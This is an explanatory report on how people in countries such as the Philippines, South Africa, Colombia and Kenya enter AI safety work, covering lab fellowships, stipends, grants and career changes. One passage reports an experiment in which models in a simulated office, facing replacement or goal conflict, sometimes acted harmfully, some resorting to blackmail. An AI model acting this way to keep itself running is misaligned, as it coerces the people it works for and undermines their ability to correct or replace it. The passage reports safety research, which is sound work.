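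If Apollo is right, the most important evaluation work is moving closer to the laboratories just as groups in Cape Town are learning to do the older kind. But somebody still has to write the tests, and they can do that without working at OpenAI. A team can test whether a released model gives dangerous advice in Zulu without any inside access, though it would need a great deal to judge whether OpenAI controls its own agents properly.

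### Conferences, visits and emigrants

Conferences let people from distant groups hand their work directly to someone who can use it. Apart's researchers wrote a critique of the cybersecurity tests that Meta used for its Llama models and delivered it to Meta's internal team at a conference. Emailing it might have achieved the same, but a busy engineer can easily ignore an email. Apart says the work also helped get its staff invited to speak at the EU AI Office's first workshop on evaluations.

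Travelling to meet researchers works best for people who already have work to show. A beginner at a large conference may come home with no new contacts. The visitor or a funder has to pay for the trip, while the people being visited give up only an hour. A group with $3,000 a year could spend most of it on one intercontinental trip, so it should probably send the member who has a finished paper and a list of six people to see.

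Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, offers longer visits. It takes visiting fellows every quarter, pays for their travel and housing, and guides them through the visa process. It wants people who work full-time on AI safety, but encourages anyone who is unsure to apply. The fellowship could suit a salaried researcher from Cape Town. Gelves, who organised the Bogotá hackathon on nights and weekends, would find it harder to make his case, even though a month among more than 100 researchers might help his group more than it would help the Cape Town researcher's.

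Emigrants should be the easiest mentors to reach, since they know the local universities and often still have friends there. Masakhane's members abroad have shown that mentoring by emigrants can work. National AI safety groups have fewer emigrants to ask, because so few work in the field. The Cape Town fellowship found its mentors through the Cooperative AI Foundation rather than a diaspora, and chose them for their research subject.

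An emigrant mentor may also understand a student's practical problems better than a more eminent stranger. Someone who once applied for a British visa from Bogotá, for example, knows which letter to ask for. But the only Colombian at a laboratory will hear from more ambitious students in Colombia than they can supervise. Groups could ask for a smaller commitment, such as a monthly video call with several students.

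### Who may apply to the laboratories' own fellowships

Frontier laboratories offer the closest link, which is a few months of paid research with one of their staff. Whether someone in a lower-resource country can take part depends on the laboratory.

For its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic required fellows to have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada and to be in that country during the programme. Fellows could work remotely from there, but Anthropic did not sponsor visas. A job-board copy of Anthropic's notice for its January 2027 round, in economics and policy, has the same rules on work permits and sponsorship. So a Filipino in Manila without such a permit can't take part.

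OpenAI is more flexible about where fellows work, at least on paper. They can work remotely or use a workspace at Constellation in Berkeley. The public announcement doesn't restrict applicants by country, but the eligibility rules were left to the application form, so someone in Kenya would have had to check the form. Applications closed on 3 May 2026, and OpenAI hasn't yet published results from the pilot.

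| Programme | Where fellows work | Visa help | Stipend | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | United States, Britain or Canada | No sponsorship | $3,850 a week in the United States | About $15,000 a month |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Berkeley or remotely | Rules in the application form | Monthly, amount in the application form | Computing support and credits |
| Constellation's Astra fellowship | Berkeley | Support and guidance | $8,400 a month | About $15,000 a month |
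| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | Cape Town | Help with extensions | $3,000 a month | $410 budgeted for three months, plus a donation |

Anthropic's rule matters because its fellowship has become a large recruiting channel. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, over 65% have published work from it, and over 35% of past fellows later joined the company full-time. If the 35% figure applies to all 200, about 70 fellows have joined.

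Anthropic sponsors visas for permanent staff. It would therefore try to bring a Kenyan to San Francisco for a job, but not for its four-month fellowship, where many people show that they are qualified for one. This may be reasonable, since a visa for a short research placement can take longer to arrange than the placement lasts, and the company has plenty of applicants who don't need one. But Constellation, which handles recruitment for Anthropic's fellowship, offers visa support for its own, so the problem may be solvable.

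Some people from lower-resource countries can still qualify. A Nigerian who has just finished a master's degree in Britain may have a visa that allows work, and so may someone whose spouse has a job in Canada. The rule therefore favours people who have already left their country. An organiser advising a gifted 20-year-old should probably mention this early, since where she does her master's degree may decide whether the fellowship is open to her at 23.

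Anthropic's fellowship attracted interest even before it became this large. Condor Camp's final report on Manifund lists it among the programmes participants applied to after the week in South Africa. Few participants reached the later stages of any programme, though it isn't clear whether work permits were a factor.

### Access to models and computing power

Fellows at the laboratories get less special access than one might expect. OpenAI gives its fellows credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems. Anthropic's fellows mostly work with freely available models and the same paid interfaces that customers use.

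Anthropic's fellows put 16 leading models from several companies into a simulated office, where the models could send emails and read confidential information. When the fellows gave a model reason to think it would be replaced, or made its goals conflict with the company's, models from every laboratory sometimes behaved harmfully, and some resorted to blackmail. A team at the University of Buenos Aires could in principle have run this experiment. It would have needed credits to use the models, good judgment about which scenarios to try, and someone to assess when the results were convincing.

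The lack of computing credits is a bigger obstacle than it may seem. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 of computing a month, or $45,000 over three months, while the Cape Town budget allowed about $410 for the same period. The cloud company Lambda also donated computing time there, but the amount doesn't seem to be public. Apart passes on $400 of free computing to each hackathon team, which is enough to test a few models on a few hundred questions but hardly enough to train one repeatedly.

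Laboratories could close much of this gap cheaply, since giving away access to their own models costs them less than the listed price. But a group risks becoming dependent on free access that the company can withdraw. If its research reflects badly on the company's model, the group will wonder whether its next application will succeed, even if nobody at the company would consider punishing it.

Published tools don't have this problem. Another group of Anthropic's fellows developed and released a tool that anyone can use to trace some of the steps a model takes towards an answer. A student in Hanoi can apply it to a supported open model without asking permission, and Anthropic can't take it back. Tools like this are probably more useful to distant researchers than a few hundred dollars of credits, provided someone nearby can help interpret the results.

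### Whether groups should want to be close to the laboratories

In 2026 it became harder for organisers to assume, as most had, that a mentor from a frontier laboratory was clearly desirable. On 8 October the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He doesn't expect governments to regulate in time either. He wants safety-minded staff to move to organisations without shareholders, such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal.

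Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He is also recruiting, and LawZero would gain from the people he hopes to persuade, but others with less to gain have reached a view similar to his. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains his move to METR by saying that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Anthropic had listed Benton among the possible mentors for its 2026 fellows. A group whose only link to the company was Benton would have needed to find a new contact there.

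Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, applies the criticism to training programmes. He distinguishes the inside game, which means building trust with the laboratories and looking for compromises, from the outside game of public pressure. He thinks the field has put too much effort into the inside game, and gives as an example the very high value placed on mentors from frontier laboratories. He has heard of people who apply to safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a laboratory job, and he thinks junior researchers are too cautious about criticising a possible employer. Much of this is based on his impressions and what people have told him, but it is plausible, and Anthropic's own hiring figures give applicants good reason to see its fellowship as a fast route to a job there.

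There is also a good case for working close to a laboratory. Outside research often has no effect because nobody with control over a model reads it, whereas a fellow's work can go straight into a product. One of Anthropic's fellows developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples. Anthropic says the method became a key component of the protections on its more dangerous models. A researcher in Nairobi would have found it much harder to get the method adopted.

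Some jobs hardly exist outside frontier laboratories. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving a funder to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. People who worry about catastrophe would presumably prefer that someone who shares their worry decide how Claude behaves. The same goes for people who worry about how Claude treats a user in Accra, and few of those who make such decisions have lived there.

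Contact with outsiders can be fragile even when laboratory staff want it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they argue that the company's safety staff rely on close collaboration with independent experts, and they fear that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to continue it. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, an employee now has one more reason to check with a manager before answering an email from an unknown group in Lusaka.

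Most of this argument is about people who already have a laboratory job or could easily get one, unlike a newcomer in Manila. A laboratory's offer may give her a work visa, a salary that supports her parents, and colleagues who can teach her faster than anyone at home. But it may also leave her less free to object, because if she loses the job she may have to leave the country. She would lose far more than a Canadian with savings if she followed Bengio's advice to resign.

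Independence is one advantage of distance for local groups. Researchers who have never had a laboratory's money or hoped for its jobs can publish an unflattering test without worrying about either. A ministry deciding whether to buy a chatbot should give more weight to such a test than to one the seller paid for. But independence is worth little if the test is poor, and a group with no outside contact is more likely to make a mistake that any engineer at the company would have spotted.

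Cape Town's mix of mentors looks like a reasonable compromise. Only one of the eight mentors the foundation names works at a frontier laboratory, and no laboratory appears among the programme's main funders. The fellows could learn how someone at a laboratory thinks without depending on that laboratory for their next job. A smaller group could get part of this benefit by asking one person at a laboratory to comment on a draft before publication, while paying for its own credits and keeping the final say over what it publishes.

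## Entering the field from another profession

Hardly anyone who built an AI safety group in Manila, Cape Town, Bogotá or Nairobi started their career in AI safety. Brian Tan designed user interfaces, and his WhiteBox co-founder Clark Urzo had started a virtual reality company. Tegan Green of AI Safety South Africa managed projects in the film industry. Cecil Abungu studied law, and Gelves is a political scientist.

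The paid work career changers find seems to depend a good deal on where they are willing to live. Those who stayed in their home country mostly found their first paid AI safety work running programmes, often at a group they had started. Those who wanted to do research or policy work usually went to Britain or the United States first, for a degree or a fellowship. This impression rests on a dozen or so short biographies, mostly written for donors or fellowship websites, and almost none includes what the person earned while changing careers.

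### Design, film and operations

Tan co-founded EA Philippines in 2018 and worked as a designer for a year and a half. In 2021 a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism let him work on the group full-time, and that December he became a contractor for the centre, supporting other groups. When he asked donors for a WhiteBox salary in 2023, he had been paid for community building for about two years. He didn't need much technical knowledge to make this move, as WhiteBox Research told donors that he had read most of the material for only the first three weeks of BlueDot's alignment course. He has since moved to 80,000 Hours.

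Green had also been a designer. According to the Cape Town fellowship's application on Manifund, Green organised meetups for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, led discussions for BlueDot and took a course on cooperative AI, and now runs events for AI Safety South Africa. A colleague, Imaan Khadir, has a master's degree in development policy but works in operations. Khadir directed Effective Altruism South Africa, taught AI governance for BlueDot and ran operations for two introductory courses, each with more than 100 participants.

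These people had shown their organising ability to others who later needed an organiser. This is a slow way to get hired, and much of the early work probably paid little or nothing. A month after running a good hackathon in Bogotá, Gelves was still doing AI safety work on nights and weekends.

Operations jobs in the established centres also depend on knowing people. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the notice for a 2026 panel, describes hiring as largely informal, with referrals and familiarity with the field mattering most. But one of the panellists, Joping Chai, joined Apollo Research from outside the community after working in consulting, at the online retailer Shopee and in Singapore's public service. Someone with a strong record in ordinary operations can evidently get in without years of attending meetups, though having worked for well-known employers may help.

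### Software and machine learning

Urzo's virtual reality company, Veer, started in 2015 and mainly sold a training programme for aircrew. He later worked briefly as a machine-learning engineer for a Californian start-up. In 2022 he got a small grant to switch to alignment research, and that winter he joined MATS workshops online. He was leading discussions on an introductory course by 2023, when he helped start WhiteBox. He had also spent more than 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, reading writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI.

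WhiteBox Research spent $8,837 of its first grant on salaries, which covered its three founders from about 1 December 2023 to early January 2024 and Kyle Reynoso for February. If the founders worked the hours in their application and Reynoso worked half-time, they were paid very roughly $3,000 for a full-time month. This is a decent income in Manila, where the founders said a one-bedroom flat cost at most $400 a month. Reynoso took less of a risk than the founders because he kept his day job as an engineer for an Australian start-up.

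Boyd Kane entered the field from Cape Town by doing research. He wrote software that controls how satellites spin, earned a master's degree in computer science and robotics, and did several internships at Amazon's cloud business. From January to March 2026 he was a MATS fellow. MATS then extended his fellowship, and he worked from home in Cape Town while he and a co-author submitted a paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He planned to continue in London and then look for a job. He thinks most fellows from outside the United States do their extensions in London, largely because of visas.

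Kane's experience also shows that such a fellowship would be hard to combine with a family. In *MATS 9 Retrospective & Advice* he writes that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours a day on weekdays, and some more at weekends. Job applications would have taken at least another day a week, so he advises fellows to leave them until after the fellowship. He thinks a good paper and a mentor's recommendation will help them more than applying through a company's website.

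An engineer can also do safety work at an ordinary AI company. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, a list from a fellowship in Cambridge, England, includes Anna Upreti, one of 15 people who built a large language model at the Indian company Sarvam AI. Her work included making the model safer and better at conversation in 22 Indian languages. She therefore had a salary and relevant experience before she entered any AI safety programme. Few organisers seem to mention this route. It is open only in countries with companies that train their own models, but there are more such countries each year.

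### Law and public policy

Abungu studied law at Strathmore in Nairobi, then went to Harvard and Cambridge. According to his Cambridge profile, he also lectures at Strathmore. Prakriti Bandhan, another ERA fellow, qualified as a lawyer in India and then took a master's degree at Cambridge, researching the use of AI in criminal justice. Bandhan spent a winter at the Institute for Law and AI analysing how the European Union's AI Act defines risk, and came to ERA to study how much risk the Act's code of practice should let companies accept.

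Both studied for a degree at a famous foreign university before doing paid or supported work on AI. Such a degree can cost more than a young lawyer in Nairobi earns in several years, and neither biography mentions a scholarship. ILINA now offers African graduates some of the same preparation without the degree, but it hasn't published enough about its alumni to show whether employers accept its training as a substitute.

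Some lawyers add technical training instead. LawAI's profile *Mick Yang* describes an Oxford law graduate who worked in technical management at a consultancy, began a master's in computer science, joined MATS and took a summer fellowship in European Union law. Yang writes about how companies should test their models and report the results, work that suits someone who can read both regulations and technical reports. For a lawyer in Bogotá, an online computer science course would cost much less than a year at Harvard.

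The main policy fellowships are still hard to get into from abroad. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* profiles 28 people, and none of the profiles mentions a current job or course of study in Africa, Latin America, or South or Southeast Asia. Many of the fellows come from the American armed forces, the British civil service or American universities. This is understandable, because the institute wants to influence governments that can regulate the frontier laboratories. GovAI lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went in 2025, and a Kenyan graduate would struggle to get a job at the Senate.

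Civil servants may also be able to enter the field through government work. Jack He, one of the IAPS fellows, helped set up Australia's AI safety institute while working for the country's industry department. A civil servant in India or Kenya could get similar work without moving abroad, provided the government creates the jobs. It would be sensible for a local group to identify the officials doing this work and invite them to its course.

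### Academic science

Scientists already know how to do research, so they have less to learn than a lawyer or designer. ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches the machine-learning skills used in safety research. Twelve people in its June 2026 class, almost half, had doctorates or were working towards them. Participants had studied subjects such as epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

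Even so, changing professions can take years. MATS's *Rich Barton-Cooper* describes someone who discovered AI safety four months into a physics doctorate in London. He left the doctorate in early 2018 and became a software engineer. He did not take an introductory course until 2024. In 2025 he went to the training camp ML4Good and then joined MATS, where he studied how to monitor AI systems from their visible behaviour. He now manages other fellows' research there. He reached a paid role more than seven years after discovering AI safety, but perhaps two years after his first course. He presumably lived on an engineer's salary for most of those seven years.

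A scientist can avoid some of this by changing subject within a university. Benjamin Sturgeon, who helps direct AI Safety South Africa, describes himself on Manifund as working towards a master's degree in applied mathematics at the University of Cape Town. Jonathan Shock, who runs the university's AI initiative, supervises his research, which uses interpretability to study systems that learn by trial and error. Sturgeon could do this without leaving the country or winning a place on a foreign fellowship, but he needed an interested professor, and most universities in these countries don't have one.

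### Why the stories look better than the odds

BlueDot Impact's podcast, *BlueDot Stories*, has interviewed Ashyana-Jasmine Kachra, who had a politics degree and 700 job rejections before becoming an AI ethics and safety manager at Google DeepMind. In BlueDot Impact's *Quitting FinTech for AI Safety*, Milos Borenovic, who grew up in Serbia and has a doctorate in electrical engineering, explains how he gave up running a company, took BlueDot's courses and joined a firm that builds security into AI hardware. These stories are encouraging, but a podcast about people who work in AI safety leaves out those who tried to enter the field and gave up.

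Suppose 100 people in Manila each spend a year trying to enter the field, and ten find paid work. Eight of those ten tell their story publicly, but only five of the other 90 do. Anyone who reads all 13 stories will find that 62% ended in paid work, although the true figure was 10%. This is survivorship bias, and it affects every biography in the sections above.

A programme's success rate can overstate its effect even when it counts every participant, because the programme selects people who might have succeeded anyway. If a fellowship takes the 20 best of 100 applicants, 12 of them might have found jobs within a year without it. If 14 have jobs a year later, the fellowship can truthfully report that 70% succeeded, though it made the difference for only two.

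A similar problem arises when some alumni don't answer a survey. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of the 72 people who replied were working on alignment or control, but about 85 others didn't reply. If they were half as likely as those who replied to be doing this work, the share among all alumni would be 57%. The share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them were, to 90%, if all of them were.

### What BlueDot, ARENA and MATS report

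BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course. It also says that it has more than 10,000 alumni and that only a few thousand people in the world are working to make AI go well. A quarter of those alumni would be more than 2,500 people, a large share of that workforce. So BlueDot probably uses a broad definition of "impactful", or the figure describes a smaller group of graduates. Some may also have been working in the field when they enrolled. A course lasts 25 to 40 hours, which seems too short to train someone from an unrelated profession, such as film production, as a researcher.

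ARENA publishes more detail. In June 2026, 26 of its 571 applicants completed the course. Six of them (23%) had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety at the end, but ARENA says all six had their offers before the course began, so the course can't have got them those jobs. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the participants were in the London office. Eight more were applying for jobs, five planned to apply, and one intended to work in a neighbouring field.

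In January 2026, seven of ARENA's 29 participants were software engineers. In June only one was, though four participants had at least a year's experience of software engineering, and eight came from AI safety jobs or other fellowships. An engineer in Nairobi with no safety experience may therefore find the course harder to enter than its subject suggests. ARENA lists participants from Turkey and Argentina in January and from India and Argentina in June, but none from Africa or Southeast Asia in either cohort.

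Participants rated being located in the London Initiative for Safe AI at 9.4 out of 10, and many said they learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner. A local programme can copy the exercises much more easily than these mealtime conversations.

MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. In another notice for the same round, it limited this figure to alumni who finished before 2025, who have had longer to find work and looked for it when fewer people were competing. Kane's rough estimate for early 2026 is that 10 to 15% of fellows had job offers during the programme or shortly afterwards. Both figures may be right, because many fellows continue on an extension before looking for work, but Kane's is safer to plan around for someone who needs an income soon after the programme.

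Getting in is difficult too. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 and 126 offers, or 5.7%. The offer rate was 6.4% for people who chose the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on AI systems, and 3.8% for those who chose policy and strategy. Policy is therefore not an easier way in for people who can't code, though the comparison is a little rough because applicants could choose several tracks.

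MATS (2026) found that a reference from an AI safety organisation helped an applicant's chances more than any other type of reference. Somebody far from the field's main centres, in Lusaka for example, is unlikely to know such a referee, but can get one through a remote project or a local group with a good reputation. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants as candidates for an offer, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. This doesn't prove that trying again helps, because the weakest applicants may not come back, but one rejection is no reason to give up.

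Rejection is also weaker evidence of low ability than people may fear. Across three cohorts, the information on application forms explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Coding test results predicted which applicants got in, but not how well they did afterwards.

None of these programmes has published job outcomes by country, so it is unclear whether a Kenyan ARENA graduate has the same chances as a British one. The closest thing to local data is a claim from Leo Hyams, who founded AI Safety South Africa and, according to his profile, still does contract work as a machine-learning engineer. He says he has helped at least ten people make major decisions to move into AI safety, including a software engineer at BlueDot and a MATS fellow. Ten is a good number for one city, but he doesn't say how many others he advised.

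#### A course for people who can't leave

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches part of ARENA's course on Saturdays, for people who can't leave a job or family. It ran in Sydney and Melbourne for 14 weeks from March 2025. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that 19 of 21 participants finished. Three got part-time AI safety roles directly because of their projects, and one joined a research programme.

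TARA participants paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back if they finished. The course cost 899 Australian dollars (somewhat under US$600) per person, and an extra student would have cost less than half that. WhiteBox spent about US$5,600 for each person it accepted on a similar Saturday schedule. The comparison isn't quite fair, since TARA used volunteers, free rooms and a finished curriculum, while WhiteBox paid its staff, wrote its own material and added a research phase. But a group starting in Manila today could use TARA's method, with one paid teaching assistant helping by video.

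The three part-time roles are harder to copy. Australia has a government AI safety institute and many more local employers than the Philippines, though it isn't an established centre. In a weaker job market, the same course might train engineers equally well but lead to no placements.

### What a fellowship pays

A fellowship's stipend decides who can afford to accept a place, and stipends vary enormously.

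| Programme | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| TARA, 2025 | Saturdays for 14 weeks | None |
| WhiteBox, first cohort | 10–15 hours a week for about six months | About $178 in total |
| AISAR, Buenos Aires | 20 hours a week for six months | About $600 a month |
| ILINA, Nairobi and remote | At least 20 hours a week for four months, after a seminar | $12,000 sought per fellow |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, Cape Town | Three months, full-time | $3,000 a month, plus housing |
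| MATS, autumn 2026 | Full-time | $5,000 a month, plus housing |

AISAR pays about $7 an hour. The Cape Town fellowship pays about $17 an hour, assuming a 40-hour week. That fellowship and MATS also provide housing, meals and help with travel. ILINA's figure is hard to compare because it is a budget per fellow, which usually includes staff and other costs. Stipends made up 46% of the Cape Town fellowship's budget. If ILINA spent the same share, a fellow would get about $5,500, or $1,400 for each month of research.

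An engineer might earn $2,000 a month after tax and send $400 of it to her parents. These figures are invented, and engineers' pay differs a lot between Manila and Cape Town and even more between local and foreign employers. In the Cape Town fellowship she would earn $9,000 in three months instead of $6,000 and pay no rent, so the fellowship itself would leave her better off.

Her difficulty starts in the fourth month. The extra $3,000 replaces only six weeks of her salary, and a new job may take much longer to find. After six months without work, she would be $9,000 worse off than if she had never applied, and her parents would still need their $400. *To the Bat Mobile* describes a mid-career sabbatical spent looking for a way into AI safety. The author spent about 40% of the time on job applications and work tests, and only about 20% on learning new skills.

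AISAR would suit the same engineer only if her employer let her work half-time. She would then earn $1,600 a month and lose $2,400 over the six months. If she had to resign, she would lose $8,400 and have $200 a month to live on after paying her parents. But for a student with no salary, $600 a month is a gain, and the scholarship may keep him from taking a job in a bank. AISAR's choice of advanced students therefore makes financial as well as academic sense.

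These sums also suggest that low stipends select for people with rich parents, no dependants or a job they can do at night, rather than for commitment, as people sometimes hope. Engineers good enough to work remotely for a foreign company, like Reynoso, are the people a local programme would most like to have, but they give up the most by leaving their jobs. A fellowship that can't pay more could end when employers are hiring, or keep paying for two months afterwards. Individual career grants sometimes cover the same gap in income.

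### Junior jobs in 2026

People who leave a steady job to enter the field now also have to worry that AI systems will do the work they are training for. Beginners usually work on a problem someone else has defined, trying one variation after another to improve a metric. If AI agents can do that faster and more cheaply, research teams have less reason to hire someone who needs a year of training first. Someone still has to decide which problems matter and notice when an improved score is misleading, but few people can do this well until they have run many experiments themselves.

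In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, says organisations have most wanted "iterators", his term for people who develop an existing research idea through experiments. He says this is starting to change as the organisations grow and coding agents make the engineering easier. The change could help a scientist or lawyer who has good ideas but codes badly, but it hurts a software engineer whose main advantage was writing code.

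It isn't clear that junior openings have fallen, because nobody seems to have published a count of entry-level AI safety vacancies for 2025 and 2026. At the end of ARENA's autumn 2025 course, four participants had confirmed offers and at least two were in hiring processes. Four participants in the January 2026 class were in hiring processes. In the June class, six were in hiring processes and another six already had jobs. These numbers are small and the classes differed, but they show no collapse in hiring. MATS has moved from two fellowships a year to three, so there are also more training places.

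The number of competitors has grown. ARENA had about 280 applications for its autumn 2025 course and 571 for its June course. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that completed applications rose from 1,296 to 2,210 between its last two rounds. Even if the number of junior jobs has stayed the same, each applicant's chance of getting one has probably dropped. For someone in Manila, this may matter more than automation for now.

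The prospects look better for people who can run organisations or programmes. Kidd thinks a shortage of strong founders, field-builders and grantmakers is holding back the field's growth, and that this is why its programmes and jobs are so selective. Constellation started a three-month residency in Berkeley in summer 2026 to bring generalists into AI safety, and MATS opened a track for founders and field-builders that autumn. GovAI plans to adapt its programmes to careers outside research and policy.

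Organisers in lower-resource countries already have experience relevant to operations jobs. Gelves ran the Bogotá hackathon alongside a full-time job, and few applicants for an operations post in London would have done anything similar. But if employers hire mostly through referrals, he may still need a recommendation from Apart Research or somebody else an employer knows.

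## Grants, salaries and dependence on foreign funders

Someone who wants to run an AI safety group in Bogotá or Buenos Aires usually has to raise their own salary, whereas an operations job in London comes with one. Most groups start with a few thousand dollars for a course or a hackathon, and few raise much more. The table lists the main grants to four groups that did. None of these grants came from a funder in the Philippines, Argentina or South Africa.

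| Recipient | Date | Amount | Funder | Purpose | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteBox | 2023 | $12,000 | Manifund, through Renan Araujo | First cohort | Recipient |
| WhiteBox | December 2023 | $61,460 | Long-Term Future Fund | Nine-month pilot of the training programme | Funder |
| WhiteBox | September 2024 | $93,200 | Long-Term Future Fund | Mainly the second cohort | Recipient |
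| AISAR | March 2025 | $77,000 | Open Philanthropy | Six-month research scholarships | Funder |
| BAISH | By mid-2026 | $15,000 | BlueDot Impact | Courses in person | Recipient |
| BAISH | By mid-2026 | $12,500 | Coefficient Giving | University group | Recipient |
| BAISH | By mid-2026 | $6,000 | Kairos | Pathfinder Fellowship | Recipient |
| BAISH | By mid-2026 | $27,000 | grantmaking.ai | Probably salaries | Recipient |
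| AI Safety South Africa | By late 2025 | $117,000 | Open Philanthropy | General support | Recipient |
| AI Safety South Africa | 2025 | $134,000 | UK AI Security Institute | Research on how to test AI systems | Recipient |

These grants total about $555,000 over roughly three years, a small sum for these funders. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which specialised in small grants to new projects, paid for most of WhiteBox's two cohorts. In January 2024 the LTFF gave one independent researcher $200,000 for a year's work, more than WhiteBox appears to have raised in total, based on public figures.

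### Where the figures disagree

Funders' own records confirm two of the amounts. Good Ventures lists the $77,000 for AISAR. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' report on the LTFF's grants from May 2023 to March 2024 lists $61,460 under Brian Tan's name. The report dates the award to December 2023, whereas Tan told donors it was approved in November, but a funder can easily record a grant some weeks after telling the recipient.

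The regrant and the first LTFF grant add up to $73,460, the amount the founders had originally asked for, and four small gifts brought the total to $73,880. WhiteBox Research later said it had raised $72,490, which is $1,390 less. Using the higher figure would add only about $100 to the cost per person accepted.

Public databases omit some grants, so a missing record doesn't prove that a grant never existed, and any total based on these databases is likely to be too low. In those 11 months alone, 13 LTFF grantees, who received about $530,000 between them, asked the fund not to publish a report on their grants. Another 25 asked for anonymity.

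### Regrants, career grants and fiscal sponsors

WhiteBox's first $12,000 was a regrant, which Araujo could make from his Manifund budget without committee approval. Large funders seldom make grants this small. According to guidance reproduced by the listings site Granted AI, the philanthropic adviser Longview rarely considers anything under $200,000, while regrants are fast and can be small.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) defends the method with one success. Four regranters granted $143,000 to the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if the first grant had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than its entire regranting budget of $5.2 million so far. This is a fair argument for taking chances on new groups, but a donor can't sell a share in a research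 group, and one success is weak evidence of how a typical regrant turns out.

A career grant pays an individual to study, do research or change profession. In June 2023 the LTFF gave Benjamin Sturgeon, now of AI Safety South Africa, $12,000 for four months of research and community building in the country, including reading groups and hackathons. His grant cost the fund $3,000 a month, much less than the almost $11,700 a month it gave two months later to someone working with a professor at the University of Maryland, who received $70,000 for six months of study. Some of the fund's grants were tiny, including $500 for a student's laptop.

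Rapid grants are smaller sums for a specific activity. Three from BlueDot, totaling $15,000, helped BAISH run eight groups through BlueDot's courses, at less than $2,000 per group.

Many new groups are not legal entities, so they need a fiscal sponsor. The ILINA Program uses the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as its sponsor. When Manifund approved money for ILINA in 2026, Abungu first had to ask how to get it to the sponsor. In their Manifund budget, the organisers of the Cape Town fellowship set aside 8% of the total for fiscal sponsorship, or about $1,640 per fellow. That was four times the amount for each fellow's computing. Sponsorship may still be cheaper than registering a charity and hiring an accountant, but organisers should include the fee in their first application.

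It also helps if somebody at the funder already likes the group's work. Zhang and colleagues describe a vote on a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which runs the directory of local groups. The grant passed with strong support from one fund manager, although two others who examined it weren't convinced. The fund's general policy was to lean towards a grant if one manager was very excited and the rest were more neutral. That policy is a sensible way to find unusual projects, but it favours applicants who know a fund manager, which somebody starting out in Lusaka probably doesn't.

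### Money for events and money for salaries

BAISH has 16 volunteers. It says that its earlier funding covers day-to-day spending and that its contracts don't allow it to spend the money on salaries. When it hired a part-time operations lead and some community managers, its directors paid them with their own money.

The group asked donors for at least $27,000, enough to employ one full-time and one half-time person for six months at a full-time rate of $3,000 a month. The full-time employee would look for talented people, run events and deal with other organisations, and the half-time employee would handle operations. With $45,000, the group would also hire someone to lead work on governance. The grant from grantmaking.ai is for exactly $27,000, so it presumably covers the smaller plan.

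Funders have understandable reasons to prefer events to salaries. A hackathon takes a weekend, after which the organiser can send photographs, receipts and a list of projects. At BAISH's rate, employing one full-time organiser for six months costs $18,000, about as much as five hackathons like the one in Bogotá, and the funder may have little visible evidence of results at the end.

But this preference leaves groups with money for food and nobody free to follow up, as Gelves described after Bogotá. A funder that has already paid for eight courses in one city should probably consider paying someone to follow up with the graduates.

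Six months is also a short contract for the senior people BAISH wants, since an experienced manager in Buenos Aires would have to leave a steady job for a post that may end when the contract does. BAISH thinks that if the plan fails, the most likely reason will be that it couldn't find the right person, though it has someone in mind.

WhiteBox got money for salaries, but its staff still couldn't plan far ahead. In spring 2024 Tan warned that the funding would last only until July or August. Meta Charity Funders had turned WhiteBox down. In mid-August, with two weeks of the first cohort left, the team was still waiting for the LTFF to decide whether to fund the next one. The LTFF replied in September. That month, fourteen donations on Manifund, totaling $2,005, paid part of the staff's salaries.

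### What the FTX collapse did

The failure of FTX in November 2022 wiped out billions of dollars that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had earmarked for good causes, as Kahn (2022) reported in *Fortune*. When Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help, it noted that the losses also affected people expecting smaller grants from organisations to which the FTX Future Fund had promised money.

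*How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency* describes a founder who was still waiting for a grant when he learned on 9 November that payments had stopped. A commenter on *From passion to depression and pessimism*, whose funder (presumably FTX) had collapsed, says they had left a stable job for this kind of work and had no family money to fall back on. They felt "ghosted and unsupported" despite promises of help, and returned to their home country, far from the movement's centres, to start again.

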